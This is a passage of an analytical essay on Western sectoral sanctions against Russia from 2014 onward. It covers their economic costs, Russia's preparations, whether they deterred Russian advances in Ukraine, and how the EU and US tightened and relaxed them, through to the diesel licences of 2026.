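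The costs were also uneven. Another 2016 study, by Moret and colleagues, compared trade before and after the crisis and found that the Baltic states, which border Russia and traded heavily with it, lost the most relative to their size. Ahn and Ludema had reached a similar result that year.

Russia deliberately added to these losses in August 2014 by banning most meat, fish, dairy products, fruit and vegetables from the European Union, the United States, Canada, Australia and Norway. The ban was meant to last a year, but Russia kept extending it. A Polish apple grower or a Lithuanian dairy could lose its main export market over a dispute about bank loans. EU governments had to deal with angry farmers, which gave Russia some influence over domestic politics in the countries that had to agree on each renewal of the sanctions.

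The ban hurt Russians too. It raised food prices when the fall of the rouble was already pushing them up, and it left shoppers with less choice. Russian farmers and food companies gained from the loss of foreign competition. As with the help for sanctioned firms, ordinary households paid and particular producers benefited. But Russia imposed the ban itself, so it would be wrong to count the harm simply as damage done by Western sanctions.

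Banks in the sanctioning states also had to spend money on lawyers and systems for checking customers. Ahn's 2022 slides cite surveys that put the yearly cost of such systems at more than $25 billion for American banks and $83 billion for European ones. These sums include checks for money laundering and every other sanctions programme, so the sectoral sanctions on Russia must account for much less.

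### How Russia prepared between 2014 and 2022

The most important change was that Russia's foreign debt fell. In mid-2014, its government, banks and companies owed foreigners more than $730 billion. By the start of 2022, they owed about $480 billion. Some of the fall reflected the weaker rouble, and much of the rest came from repayments that the sanctions forced. But a firm that has paid off its foreign lenders no longer has to fear that they will refuse to renew its loans.

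The government also rebuilt its reserves of foreign currency and gold, which had fallen to about $360 billion by spring 2015 but exceeded $630 billion at the beginning of 2022. From 2017, a budget rule directed much of the income from oil prices above roughly $40 a barrel into savings. The central bank also cut the dollar's share of the reserves from nearly half in mid-2017 to about a tenth by early 2022, buying euros, yuan and gold instead.

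Payment cards were an early weak point. In March 2014 Visa and Mastercard stopped serving cards from Bank Rossiya and several other banks with blocked owners. Russia then created a national card system, which took over processing card payments inside the country and issued its first Mir cards in December 2015. The central bank also built a messaging network, SPFS, in case Russian banks lost access to SWIFT, the Belgium-based international service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. SPFS worked for payments within Russia, but few foreign banks joined it.

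Russia also looked for money in China, with much less success than is often assumed. The great exception was Yamal LNG, a project to produce and ship liquefied gas from the Arctic. Novatek held 60 percent of it, so the limits on Novatek's borrowing applied to Yamal too. The French company Total and China National Petroleum Corporation held 20 percent each. According to Keerati, the project raised money from several sources that the sanctions did not reach:

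- In 2015 it sold $2.3 billion of bonds to Russia's National Welfare Fund, which holds part of the country's oil savings.
- The same year it borrowed €3.6 billion from Sberbank and Gazprombank.
- In 2016 it borrowed €9.3 billion and 9.8 billion yuan from two Chinese state banks, the China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China.

The Chinese loans rescued the Yamal project, which Western lenders could no longer finance on normal terms. China had its own reasons to help, since one of its state companies was a partner. Keerati found hardly any other borrowing by Russian companies in yuan or other non-Western currencies. Most sanctioned firms turned to Moscow for the financing they had previously raised in New York and London.

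Nigmatulina notes that the Russian government took over Promsvyazbank, a large private lender, and turned it into a bank for defence companies. Promsvyazbank could then deal with companies that the United States was likely to sanction, while Russia's other big banks avoided them to protect their foreign business. In January 2018 the Russian press also reported plans for a centre, under Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin, to help the arms industry work under sanctions.

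### Did slow pressure teach Russia to resist?

Critics of the 2014 sanctions argue that by starting gently, the West showed Russia where it was weak and gave it eight years to fix those weaknesses. Keerati's findings support part of this argument. A ban on foreign loans directly affects only companies that still borrow abroad, and by 2022 there were fewer of them. Mir is another example. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their business in Russia in March 2022, Russians could still use their cards in local shops because the national system had been handling those payments for years.

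One reply is that protection is itself expensive. Ahn's slides quote the American strategist Thomas Schelling, who in 1967 compared such contests to buying a bullet to use against a man who can buy a bullet-proof vest. The bullet is a waste of money if the vest is cheap, but if the vest is expensive, the bullet has served its purpose even if nobody fires it, because the man has had to pay for the vest.

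Russia's protection against sanctions was fairly expensive. The government cannot use money it puts into reserves to build roads or lower taxes, and foreign bonds usually earn less than good investments at home. For example, if Russia earned 1 percent on $100 billion of reserves when projects at home would have earned 5 percent, it gave up $4 billion a year. Russia also lost the output that Nigmatulina attributes to poorly used capital, and the investment that companies cut when they repaid their foreign debts. These costs cannot simply be added together, because the estimates may count some of the same losses.

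But Russia had other reasons to save besides sanctions. It had been through a debt default in 1998 and a banking crisis in 2008, and its government depended on oil income, which gave it good reason to save when prices were high. Some of the reserves would have existed anyway. The money Russia spent on preparation would also be an odd measure of Western success if its leaders thought greater freedom to act was worth the expense.

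Russia's preparations also suited the sanctions of 2014 better than those of 2022. That year Western governments froze about $300 billion of the central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. Moving out of dollars had given little protection, because much of the money was in euros and other currencies whose governments joined the freeze. Western governments could not freeze the yuan reserves or the gold kept in Russia.

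The new limits on trade were also harder to offset with money, because the state can replace a foreign loan with a domestic one within weeks but cannot do the same for a specialised machine part that no Russian factory makes. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, found that Russia's imports of sanctioned products fell by 27 percent through 2023, even after some of the trade was rerouted through other countries. Output fell by 14 percent at Russian firms that had relied on those imports, and their competitors did not make up for the loss. These firms also sold less to the government, the opposite of what Nigmatulina found after 2014.

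The critics are therefore right about finance but go too far if they mean that Russia had made itself safe. Their case also depends on what much harsher sanctions would have achieved in 2014, when Russia had more foreign debt and no card system of its own. If those sanctions had failed to change Russia's conduct quickly, it would have had the same eight years to adapt and an even stronger reason to do so. If there was a mistake, it may have been leaving similar limits in place for years while Russia adapted, more than starting gently.

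## Did the sanctions change what Russia did in Ukraine?

Russia kept Crimea, and the war in eastern Ukraine continued. The sanctions may have helped stop Russia from taking more land in 2014 and 2015, but nobody outside the Russian government can prove it. In February 2022 Russia invaded the whole country despite threats of much harsher sanctions. Whether the 2014 sanctions worked depends on which aim they are judged by, because they had little chance of recovering Crimea but might still have protected other Ukrainian cities.

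### Getting Crimea back

Russia annexed Crimea four months before the sectoral sanctions began. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Economic Warfare, With Edward Fishman*, Fishman recalled that the Obama administration thought sanctions were very unlikely to force Russia out of Crimea in the foreseeable future. Russia had made the peninsula part of its territory by law, so giving it back would have been a drastic step.

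*The impact of Western sanctions on Russia* (Åslund and Snegovaya, 2021) describes a more modest goal, isolating Crimea. Separate sanctions banned most Western business there. The peninsula's foreign trade fell by 90 percent, and Russia's largest state banks stayed away. Russia did not withdraw, even though a Russian economist estimated that supporting Crimea cost Moscow about $5 billion a year.

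Chatham House, a British research institute, wrote in 2021 that Russia's withdrawal from Crimea had never been a goal of the sanctions. That is a slight overstatement. European leaders had said they would not accept the annexation, and the Atlantic Council's *Evaluating Western Sanctions on Russia* (2016) argued for keeping the sanctions until Russia left both Crimea and the Donbas (the Donetsk and Luhansk regions). The sanctions did not return Crimea to Ukraine, but few of the officials who designed them had expected them to.

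### Ending the war in the Donbas

The demands that Obama made in July 2014 mostly concerned the Donbas, and two agreements later signed in Minsk included similar demands. The first, signed on 5 September 2014, called for a ceasefire, international monitors, the release of prisoners and a degree of self-government for the areas that separatists held. On 19 September the parties added a memorandum that required both sides to pull their heavy guns back from the front line.

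Heavy fighting returned in January 2015. Angela Merkel and François Hollande then negotiated through the night with Putin and Ukraine's president, Petro Poroshenko, and on 12 February the parties signed the second agreement. It called for a renewed ceasefire, the withdrawal of heavy weapons and foreign fighters, local elections, a special legal status for the separatist areas, and the return of the border to Ukrainian control.

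The order of these steps became the main dispute. The text gave Ukraine full control of its border only after the elections and a political settlement. Ukraine did not want to hold elections while Russian-backed forces ran the area, and Russia would not give up the border first. Russia also claimed to be a mediator rather than a party to the war, so it could say the duties fell on Ukraine and the separatists.

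In 2017 Kyiv Post reported that the Kremlin had honoured none of the main terms of the Minsk agreements and that the war had killed 10,000 Ukrainians. Even Nigel Gould-Davies, a former British diplomat and strong supporter of the sanctions, wrote in *Sanctions on Russia Are Working*, a 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article reprinted in Majalla, that compliance with the agreements was the one goal the sanctions had failed to achieve.

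Ahn thinks shielding helps explain why Moscow did not give way. The rescues made the business elite more dependent on the Kremlin, so the people with the most influence over Putin had less reason to press him for a settlement.

According to Harrell, by 2015 Russia seemed to be escalating to just below the point where it expected new sanctions, or to a level where it thought it could bear the sanctions. It would then calm the fighting or start new talks before the West acted. If he is right, the sanctions affected the timing and size of Russia's moves but not its goal of controlling part of the Donbas.

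### What the dates can show

| Date | Sanctions and threats | Events in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | The West sanctions individuals; Obama signs Executive Order 13662 (20 March) | Russia annexes Crimea (18 March) |
| April–May 2014 | The West sanctions more people and firms and threatens broad sanctions if Russia disrupts Ukraine's presidential election | Armed separatists seize towns in the Donbas and hold a referendum (11 May); most of Ukraine votes for a president (25 May) |
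| July 2014 | The United States (16 July) and the European Union (31 July) adopt sectoral sanctions | Ukrainian troops push the separatists back; Russia sends in more weapons and fighters |
| August 2014 | European leaders ask for stronger measures within a week (30 August) | Regular Russian troops enter the war and help to rout Ukrainian forces at Ilovaisk |
| September 2014 | The West tightens the sectoral sanctions (12 September) | First Minsk agreement (5 September) and memorandum (19 September) |
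| January–February 2015 | Western leaders threaten further sanctions | Separatists take Donetsk airport; second Minsk agreement (12 February); Ukraine loses the town of Debaltseve (18 February) |

The dates show that Russia did not simply stop once sanctions hurt it. It sent its regular army into Ukraine a few weeks after the first sectoral sanctions. The September sanctions could not have caused the first ceasefire, because they came a week after it. The July sanctions had done little damage by then, because most of the debts that Russian companies would struggle to refinance had not yet fallen due, and oil still sold for about $100 a barrel.

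Fear of further sanctions fits the dates better, since the ceasefire came six days after European leaders asked for stronger measures. But Russia and the separatists had just won a major battle, and they may have wanted a truce simply to keep what they had gained.

Harrell calls the record mixed, but he thinks the threat of sanctions may have influenced Russia at three moments. In May 2014 Russia mostly allowed Ukraine's election to go ahead outside the areas that separatists controlled. In September it accepted parts of a ceasefire, and in February 2015 it did not seize Mariupol, a port on the Sea of Azov.

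The European Leadership Network's *The impact of sanctions on Russian policy* draws a stronger conclusion from similar evidence, that sanctions ruled out a repeat of the Crimean annexation. Russia annexed Crimea two days after the referendum there, but it ignored the results of the May referendum in Donetsk and Luhansk. When the separatists held elections in November, Moscow said it "respected but did not recognize" them. But Russia had already held back in May, two months before the first limits on lending. Threats of sanctions might explain that restraint, or Russia may never have planned to annex the Donbas in 2014.

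### The case that sanctions held Russia back

The best argument for the sanctions concerns Mariupol in September 2014. The city lay between Russia and Crimea, which Russia had no land route to. Russian troops had just beaten the Ukrainian army nearby, yet they did not take the city. The argument is that Russia held back because its banks and companies owed large sums abroad and the West could still impose much harsher sanctions.

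The economists Itskhoki and Ribakova (2024) think the 2014 sanctions probably contributed to Russia's decision not to advance farther, because Russia was unprepared for additional financial sanctions. Christie, in *The Design and Impact of Western Economic Sanctions against Russia*, also credits the combination of limited sanctions and credible threats of more. Gould-Davies names two such threats: to restrict trade in Russian government debt and to cut Russia off from international payment systems. He believes they helped save Mariupol in September and discourage a further advance after the victory at Debaltseve five months later.

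Fried, the State Department's sanctions coordinator, seems to agree. WebJosh's *A look at US sanctions on Russia, Iran* appears to quote him as saying Putin "retreated somewhat from his initial war aims".

Almost all of this case rests on inference from events, which weakens it. Gould-Davies writes of "strong evidence" but cites no Russian document or witness. Åslund and Snegovaya go further and say the sanctions stopped an offensive that Putin had announced in advance. They rely on his television appearance of 17 April 2014, when he used the tsarist name Novorossiya, or New Russia, for a region from Kharkiv to Odesa. He said that Russia had lost this land and that Russian speakers there needed protection, but he did not describe a military plan. Later in their report, they call the sanctions only "a likely reason" why he did not take the region.

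*Sanctions against Russia* (2022), published by the Helsinki research centre Hybrid CoE, credits the sanctions with freezing the conflict near the line agreed in September 2014. That is roughly true of most of the front, but whatever restrained Russia did not prevent the attack on Debaltseve, which was on Ukraine's side of the line and which Ukraine lost days after the second Minsk agreement.

### Other reasons for Russia to stop

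Ukrainian resistance is another possible explanation. The revolt took hold in only parts of two of the regions Putin had named, and attempts to spread it to Kharkiv and Odesa failed. By July the separatists were close to defeat. Russia would have needed a large army to take all of Novorossiya and hold hostile cities, at a time when it still denied having troops in Ukraine.

This better explains why Russia did not try to conquer half of Ukraine than why it stopped outside Mariupol. The battles of Ilovaisk and Debaltseve suggest that Russia's regular army could have defeated the city's defenders, though perhaps with heavy losses. Chatham House credits both Ukraine's military resolve and the prospect of sanctions with stopping Russia there, which seems more plausible than crediting either alone.

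The fall in oil prices cannot explain the first ceasefire, because prices had only begun to fall by then, but it matters more for the second. Fishman writes that Russia's economy was shrinking at an annual rate of about 10 percent that winter, that Russia openly gave up the goal of Novorossiya, and that Putin was eager for a truce by early 2015. It is hard to treat the sanctions and the oil price as rival explanations for the second ceasefire, because each made the other's effects worse. According to Leifheit, Fried made the same point in *Low Oil Price 'Multiplies the Force of Russian Sanctions'*.

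Moscow may also have got roughly what it wanted. A Donbas with special status inside Ukraine could have given Russia lasting influence over Ukrainian policy, for less money and risk than annexation. That would explain why Russia did not recognise the separatists' votes. But this theory could fit almost any Russian decision to stop. It also leaves open whether Russia chose the limited goal freely or settled for it because the larger one had become too expensive.

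Fear of further sanctions was probably one of several reasons why Russia did not take Mariupol, but the evidence is too weak to say that Russia would have taken the city without that fear. The evidence that damage from existing sanctions stopped the advance in September is even weaker, since they had done so little damage by then.

### What other governments saw

The sanctions were also meant to warn other countries against seizing land. Gould-Davies argues that sanctions show resolve better than words do because they are costly to the states that impose them. He adds that cooperation on sanctions prepared Western governments to act together in 2018, when they expelled about 150 Russian intelligence officers after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Britain. Chatham House says that the sanctions also raised Ukrainian morale.

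The United States and the European Union kept their sanctions in force for years, which is good evidence of cooperation. But neither Gould-Davies nor Chatham House identifies a government that gave up an attack because of what had happened to Russia. Such a case would be very hard to find even if it existed.

The message to Moscow was also less clear than officials hoped. The American political scientist Drezner notes in *Lose-Lose* that the United States and Europe often quarrelled in public over how far to go. Europe did little to hurt Russia's economy before the destruction of Flight MH17. The European Union's own research institute, EUISS, wrote in *Russia sanctions* that the early measures had been meant to signal rather than to hurt, and that events had shown signals were not enough. Observers in 2014 could have concluded either that the West would punish the seizure of territory or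 that it would take months to agree on sanctions it could easily afford.

### Why the threats of 2022 failed

In the autumn of 2021 American intelligence agencies learned that Putin intended to invade Ukraine on a much larger scale. This time the West could threaten sanctions before the attack. President Biden promised "the most severe sanctions that have ever been imposed", and European leaders made similar threats. Daleep Singh, by then a White House adviser, said the best sanctions were those nobody had to use. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. In a commentary days later, CNAS (2022), a research institute in Washington, called the new sanctions a failure of deterrence, despite the impressive diplomacy behind them.

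Fishman traces the failure to the winter of 2014–15. Some American and European officials wanted to increase the pressure while Russia's economy was in crisis, but European leaders feared the crisis would spread to the euro area. After the second Minsk agreement, Russia broke the ceasefire and the West did not respond with tougher sanctions. In 2016 Obama personally warned Putin of severe sanctions if Russia kept interfering in the American election. Russia continued, and the sanctions that followed were minor. Fishman thinks Putin concluded that the West lacked the will for real economic warfare.

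Fishman's best evidence is where Russia's central bank kept its reserves. He argues that Putin would have moved far more of them into gold, yuan or even banknotes if he had expected the freeze that Western governments agreed on two days after the invasion.

That inference is reasonable but limited. Russia had few other places to keep such a large sum in a form it could easily spend. The central bank may not have known about the invasion plans, and Putin may have expected to win before sanctions mattered. Drezner reports that Russian officials warned Putin a month before the war that the cost of sanctions would be severe, but he could have believed them and still doubted that the West would impose the sanctions.

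The threat was also vague because, according to Fishman, the allies had not agreed on how far they would go, and neither the United States nor Europe had thoroughly studied freezing the central bank's reserves. He believes a firm commitment in advance might have given them a much better chance of preventing the war. But Drezner points out that the West could hardly prove its unity without revealing its plans. If it had announced that it would freeze Russia's reserves in London and Frankfurt, Russia could have moved them before attacking.

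Other signals weakened the threat. Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, wavered on whether an invasion would stop Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia. The United States and its allies said early on that they would not fight for Ukraine (London Defence Conference, *Do sanctions deter*, 2024). Russia had spent years preparing for financial pressure, and in January 2022 its finance minister, Anton Siluanov, called possible new sanctions unpleasant but "do-able".

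Gould-Davies thought in 2018 that harsher sanctions in 2014 would have deterred Russia more strongly. The Atlantic Council's 2016 report listed the strongest steps the West could still take, which were to stop buying Russia's oil and gas and to block the banks and companies that the Russian state controls. Such sanctions would have shown that the West was willing to bear real costs.

But harsher sanctions would have left the West with fewer threats to make later. If it had cut Russia off from payment systems in July 2014, it could not have threatened to do so to protect Mariupol in September. It could have offered to lift the sanctions instead, but Russia would have had to believe the offer. The argument also holds only if European governments would have accepted the economic losses. Fishman's own account shows that the damage from much milder sanctions and cheap oil frightened them.

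### Whether any economic threat could have worked

Drezner doubts that a purely economic threat could have stopped Putin in 2022, however clearly the West had made it. Control of Ukraine had long been Putin's main strategic goal, and he was running out of time as the country moved closer to the West. Drezner also says that sanctions meant to deter a great power or make it give up territory have mostly failed. It is harder to make a government reverse a policy than to stop it from starting one, because a public retreat damages the government politically. Even Iran and Venezuela, both much weaker than Russia, made no significant concessions when American sanctions crippled their economies in the years before 2022.

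FPRI's *Reviving the Prospects for Coercive Diplomacy in Ukraine* (2022) also cites earlier cases in which the West failed to deter Russia, including Russia's cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and its invasion of Georgia in 2008. These cases support Drezner's pessimism, although they tested Western deterrence as a whole rather than sanctions alone.

This view explains the loss of Crimea and the invasion of 2022 well. It explains Mariupol less well, because Russia could stop there without giving anything up. Iran's nuclear agreement of 2015 also shows that economic pressure can win concessions on an important goal, though Iran conceded less by accepting limits on its nuclear programme than Putin would have by withdrawing from Ukraine. Drezner himself says it is hard to verify whether threats restrained Russia in 2014, and that any effect they had was short-lived.

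A delay could still have been valuable, since Ukraine had a far stronger army in 2022 than in 2014, but Russia also used those years to prepare.

### Threats that leave no sanctions to count

Sanctions are hard to judge by their record. If a threat works, the target backs down and nobody imposes sanctions, so the success may never enter the statistics. Researchers call this a selection problem, because the cases they can see are not a fair sample of all the times governments used economic pressure.

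Suppose governments threaten sanctions in 100 disputes. In 40, the target backs down at once. The governments impose sanctions in the other 60, and 15 of those targets later give way. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 25 percent (15 of 60). But if every target that backed down at once did so because of the threat, economic pressure worked in 55 of the 100 disputes. The 60 targets in the count are also the most stubborn, because those that feared sanctions most had already given in.

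Åslund and Snegovaya cite a study by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues that covered 204 cases and found sanctions at least partly successful in 34 percent of them. That rate may be a better measure of how often sanctions work after threats have failed than of how often economic pressure works overall.

The United States had threatened sectoral sanctions since March 2014, and it imposed them in July because Russia had not stopped. By then Russia had already shown that it would accept some risk of sanctions, so their failure to end the war is weak evidence of how well the threats of still harsher sanctions worked. If those threats saved Mariupol, the only visible result was that Russia did not attack the city.

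The same reasoning can make sanctions look better than they are, because a country that never planned to attack looks like one that a threat has deterred. In the example, suppose 30 of the 40 targets that backed down had never meant to act. The threats then changed only 10 decisions, and economic pressure worked in 25 of the 70 real disputes, or about 36 percent. Anyone who credits sanctions with every city that Russia did not attack overlooks that Russia may never have planned to attack some of them.

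### What Russian records could settle

The verdict on sanctions can change a lot once outsiders see inside the government, as happened with Iraq. The United Nations kept an embargo on Iraq for 13 years, and by 2001 many American officials believed it had failed. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found that Saddam Hussein had not rebuilt his nuclear programme as far as Western governments had thought. Fishman concludes that the sanctions had held back Saddam's weapons programmes without changing his goals.

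For Russia, the most useful records would be military orders from August and September 2014 and from February 2015. They could show whether Russia had planned to take Mariupol and, if so, when it dropped the plan. The sanctions could have stopped an attack on the city only if Russia had planned one. In that case, the next question would be what Putin read and heard before he abandoned the plan.

Notes from Putin's meetings might show his advisers discussing a ban from payment systems, or worrying instead about casualties, the cost of occupying the city or the terms on offer in Minsk. Estimates by the finance ministry and the central bank would be useful evidence if they reached him before the decision. An order to halt the advance because of sanctions would prove much more than a general warning that sanctions were harmful.

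The records of the January 2022 briefing would help settle the later dispute. If Putin dismissed the warnings because he thought the West would not act, Fishman is right that a clearer threat might have worked. If he believed them and chose war anyway, Drezner's view is stronger. Memoirs would be weaker evidence, because former officials have good reason to exaggerate how clearly they warned him.

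## Could the pressure be raised and lowered as intended?

Governments found the 2014 limits much easier to tighten than to relax. The United States and the European Union tightened theirs within two months, but the largest American step, from limiting the targeted companies' borrowing to blocking them, took between seven and eleven years. No government relaxed the lending limits as a reward for better Russian conduct in Ukraine. The United States eased some pressure in 2026, mainly because fuel had become expensive, but most of that relief was from newer sanctions.

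### Who could lift what

In 2014 OFAC could loosen an American limit as simply as it had imposed it. It could reissue a directive with a longer maturity limit, take a company off the SSI List or grant a licence. It granted one to the Turkish bank DenizBank less than four weeks after the limits first applied to it. Obama could also have revoked Executive Order 13662 or let the national emergency behind it expire, since an emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it. None of these steps needed a vote in Congress.

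The maturity limits would also have been simple to remove because, unlike blocking, they left no property in anyone's custody. An American bank could have made five-year loans again on the day the limit ended. Lengthening the limit would have been slightly more complicated, because OFAC judges each debt by the limit in force when the borrower issued it. Americans still could not have dealt in a one-year bond that VTB sold in Asia in 2015 unless OFAC made an exception.

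The European sanctions would expire unless all 28 member states agreed to extend them. The first package ran for one year, to 31 July 2015, and a single government could have ended it for everyone by refusing an extension. The national emergency underlying the American sanctions also had to be renewed each year, but the president could do that alone.

Unanimity also made partial relief difficult. Raising the limit from 30 days back to 90 required the same 28 votes as a renewal. Poland or Lithuania could veto a relaxation, and a government that disliked the sanctions could threaten to veto the next renewal, so the easiest compromise was usually to renew everything unchanged.

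### Minsk as the price of relief

On 19 March 2015 EU leaders tied the duration of the economic sanctions to the complete implementation of the Minsk agreements, which were supposed to stop the war in the Donbas by the end of 2015. In June they extended the sanctions to 31 January 2016, and then renewed them every six months because the Minsk terms remained unfulfilled.

This condition was much clearer than Van Rompuy's 2014 promise, but it was all or nothing. If Russia had released its prisoners and pulled back its heavy guns in 2016 while keeping control of the border, it would have earned no relief under the leaders' wording. The leaders could still have rewarded a partial step, but they published no schedule of smaller rewards for Moscow to plan around.

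Russia also could not meet the condition alone. Some of the steps were up to Ukraine, which had good reason to want the sanctions to last.

Even with a schedule, the sanctioning governments could have offered few useful small rewards by easing the maturity limit. Raising the limit to 90 days would have been worth little to a company that needed to borrow for five years, because most of the value lay in removing the limit altogether.

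Each renewal gave governments a chance to bargain. In January 2025 Hungary withheld its consent until days before the deadline, when the European Commission gave it assurances about energy supplies. At their meeting of 18–19 June 2026, EU leaders agreed to a longer extension of 12 months, to 31 July 2027 (The Brussels Times, 2026). By then the package went far beyond the 2014 limits and included a ban on seaborne Russian crude oil.

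The EU went further with its separate sanctions on individuals and companies, extending them for three years instead of the usual six months. According to Mondaq (2026), France and Luxembourg had pressed for the removal of two Russian billionaires, and the longer term was meant to prevent more such disputes. Longer terms give each government fewer chances to win concessions by threatening to block renewal. They also give the EU fewer scheduled occasions to consider whether Russia has earned relief, although it can still lift a measure early if all member governments agree.

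### What Congress changed in 2017

Many members of Congress feared that President Trump would lift the sanctions on his own. Congress passed the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA) by overwhelming majorities, and Trump signed it in August 2017. The act (*115th Congress Public Law 44*) tightened the limits and made them harder to lift.

The tightening was slow and probably had little effect. The Treasury had 60 days to shorten the maximum term of new debt to 14 days for banks and 60 days for energy companies, and the new limits took effect 60 days after that. Lenders had almost four months' notice, whereas OFAC's cut of September 2014 had taken effect immediately. Russian banks had also lost nearly all their new foreign credit by the middle of 2015, so there was little lending left to restrict.

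Congress also cited a new reason for the act, the finding by American intelligence agencies that Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the 2016 presidential election. Full compliance with Minsk would not have resolved that complaint, so a Russian official reading the act could reasonably doubt that peace in the Donbas would still be enough to end the American limits.

Section 222 wrote the 2014 executive orders into law and kept them in force for everyone already under them. To release a person or company from sanctions imposed for its activities, the president must tell Congress that it has stopped those activities or has taken "significant verifiable steps" toward stopping. He must also have reliable assurances that it will not knowingly resume them. An arms dealer could meet this test more easily than Sberbank, which OFAC had listed for operating in Russia's financial sector and which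 could hardly leave that sector.

Section 216 gave Congress time to object before the president lifted or waived any of these sanctions:

- The president sends Congress a report on the planned relief, with his reasons, and states whether he intends a significant change in policy toward Russia.
- He then waits 30 days, or 60 if he sends the report between 10 July and 7 September. He may act sooner only if Congress passes a resolution of approval.
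- If both houses pass a resolution of disapproval, he must wait up to 12 more days while he decides whether to veto it, and another 10 after a veto.
- If the resolution becomes law, he cannot grant the relief.

Suppose a president reports on 1 March that he wants to lift the lending limits on VTB. If Congress does nothing, he can lift them on 31 March. To stop him, Congress would probably have to override a veto, which takes two thirds of each house. So the act made relief slower and more public, but a president could still grant it with the support of just over a third of one house.

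When Trump signed the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act, he complained that several provisions exceeded Congress's constitutional powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's report of the same name. The Atlantic Council wanted firm sanctions, but in 2017 it also urged the government to keep its flexibility over licences and delistings. It argued that strong sanctions have unexpected consequences and that licences are a critical way of dealing with them.

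### How Rusal got off the list

The Treasury needed that flexibility within a year. On 6 April 2018 it used the 2014 orders to block Oleg Deripaska, a Russian billionaire, and several companies he controlled, including Rusal, the largest aluminium producer outside China. Buyers and banks rushed to cut ties with Rusal, and the price of aluminium rose by around 30 percent within two weeks. European factories that relied on Rusal's metal or raw materials were at risk.

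OFAC responded by repeatedly extending the deadline for companies to wind down their business with Rusal. It also made sanctions relief conditional on Deripaska giving up control. In December 2018 the Treasury told Congress it had reached a deal. Deripaska would cut his stake in En+, Rusal's parent company, from about 70 percent to about 45 percent, and independent directors would make up most of En+'s board.

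This was the first serious test of the CAATSA review. The House of Representatives voted 362 to 53 against the deal. In the Senate, 57 members voted to move toward blocking it, three short of the 60 needed, and 42 voted against. OFAC took Rusal off the SDN List on 27 January 2019, less than ten months after putting it there, but Deripaska remained blocked.

The United States thus managed to reverse only the harsher sanction. Rusal's owners could meet the condition themselves, without waiting for Ukraine to hold elections or for Russia to give up control of a border, and outsiders could check the shareholdings and board membership. The large banks and oil companies listed in 2014 had no similar way out, because their release depended on what the Russian state did.

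But the Treasury had its own reasons to want a deal, because the blocking had disrupted a world market, much as officials in 2014 had feared blocking Rosneft would. Critics in Congress thought the terms left Deripaska too much influence. The deal also did nothing about the war in Ukraine, so it is better evidence that the United States could change who controlled a company than that it could trade sanctions relief for a change in Russian policy.

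### From lending limits to blocking

The Treasury eventually blocked six of the most important companies on the 2014 list. All except Lukoil had faced limits on their borrowing.

| Company | First sectoral listing | Blocked | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTB | July 2014 | February 2022 | About 7½ years |
| Sberbank | September 2014 | April 2022 | About 7½ years |
| Gazprombank | July 2014 | November 2024 | About 10 years |
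| Gazprom Neft | September 2014 | January 2025 | About 10 years |
| Rosneft | July 2014 | October 2025 | About 11 years |
| Lukoil | September 2014 | October 2025 | About 11 years |

For most of that time, the pressure hardly changed. Despite Russia's breaches of the Minsk agreements, the only further change to the American lending limits before 2022 was the cut that Congress ordered. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Treasury ordered American banks to close the accounts through which Sberbank made dollar payments. It issued that order the same month, and about six weeks later it blocked Sberbank entirely.

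Pressure on the energy sector took longer to raise, because Gazprombank handled many foreign payments for Russian gas and the fear of higher oil prices that had protected Rosneft in 2014 lasted for years after the full invasion. The United States blocked Rosneft and Lukoil, along with more than two dozen of their subsidiaries, on 22 October 2025, according to International Trade Insights' *Executive Order 14024*.

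The Treasury took these steps under a newer order, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14024* (2021), rather than the 2014 one. President Biden signed it that April to target a wider range of "harmful foreign activities" by the Russian government. The new order also had its own lending limits. OFAC's *Directive 3 Under Executive Order 14024* restricts new debt and shares, and these restrictions appear identical in scope to those of 2014, according to the editors of a legal database that reproduces the directive.

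The later sanctions therefore added to the earlier ones. If the Treasury unblocked Sberbank tomorrow, the bank would still face the 14-day limit on American loans, which the president would have to lift separately. Congressional review under CAATSA covers the 2014 orders but not the 2021 order. So between April 2022 and September 2026, a president could have unblocked Sberbank at once, but would have had to give Congress 30 days to review a decision to lift the milder limit on its loans.

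### Relief for oil and diesel in 2026

In March 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran and oil prices surged, the Treasury temporarily allowed sales of Russian oil that was already on ships. It let the permission expire on 11 April, issued a new one on 17 April and later extended it to 17 June, according to Fakti's *US lifts sanctions on Russian crude oil shipments until June 17* (2026). The 17 April permission came two days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that there would be no extension, Scripps News reported.

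The Treasury removed two Russians and several other people and companies from its sanctions list on 20 March. It gave no reason, according to The Kyiv Independent's *US lifts sanctions on Russian nationals, Russia-linked entities*. A delisting can encourage others to change their conduct only if they know what the delisted party did to earn it.

The largest exchange was a diesel deal that Trump and Putin announced on 9 October. Russia had banned diesel exports in July after Ukrainian strikes on its oil facilities caused shortages. Under the deal it could sell diesel to the United States and other countries, and on 10 October it allowed the export of 500,000 tons, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia partially lifts ban on diesel exports after Trump-Putin deal* (2026). OFAC issued General License 135, which permits such sales until 7 April 2027, even when they involve companies blocked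 under the Russia programmes.

Legal 500's *OFAC Update* (2026) explains that this licence covers both the newer Russia regulations and the Ukraine-related ones that contain the 2014 directives. A diesel deal that would otherwise break a directive is therefore legal for six months. But the licence does not change the maturity limits, so Rosneft cannot use it to raise a five-year loan for general purposes.

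Trade was slow to follow legal permission because American banks and importers worried about legal questions and commercial risks. By 12 November 2026, none of the four tankers first expected to bring Russian diesel to the United States had unloaded there, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). This caution limited the effect of the relief, just as lenders' caution had made the 2014 sanctions stronger than the law required.

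### The Graham act and its waiver

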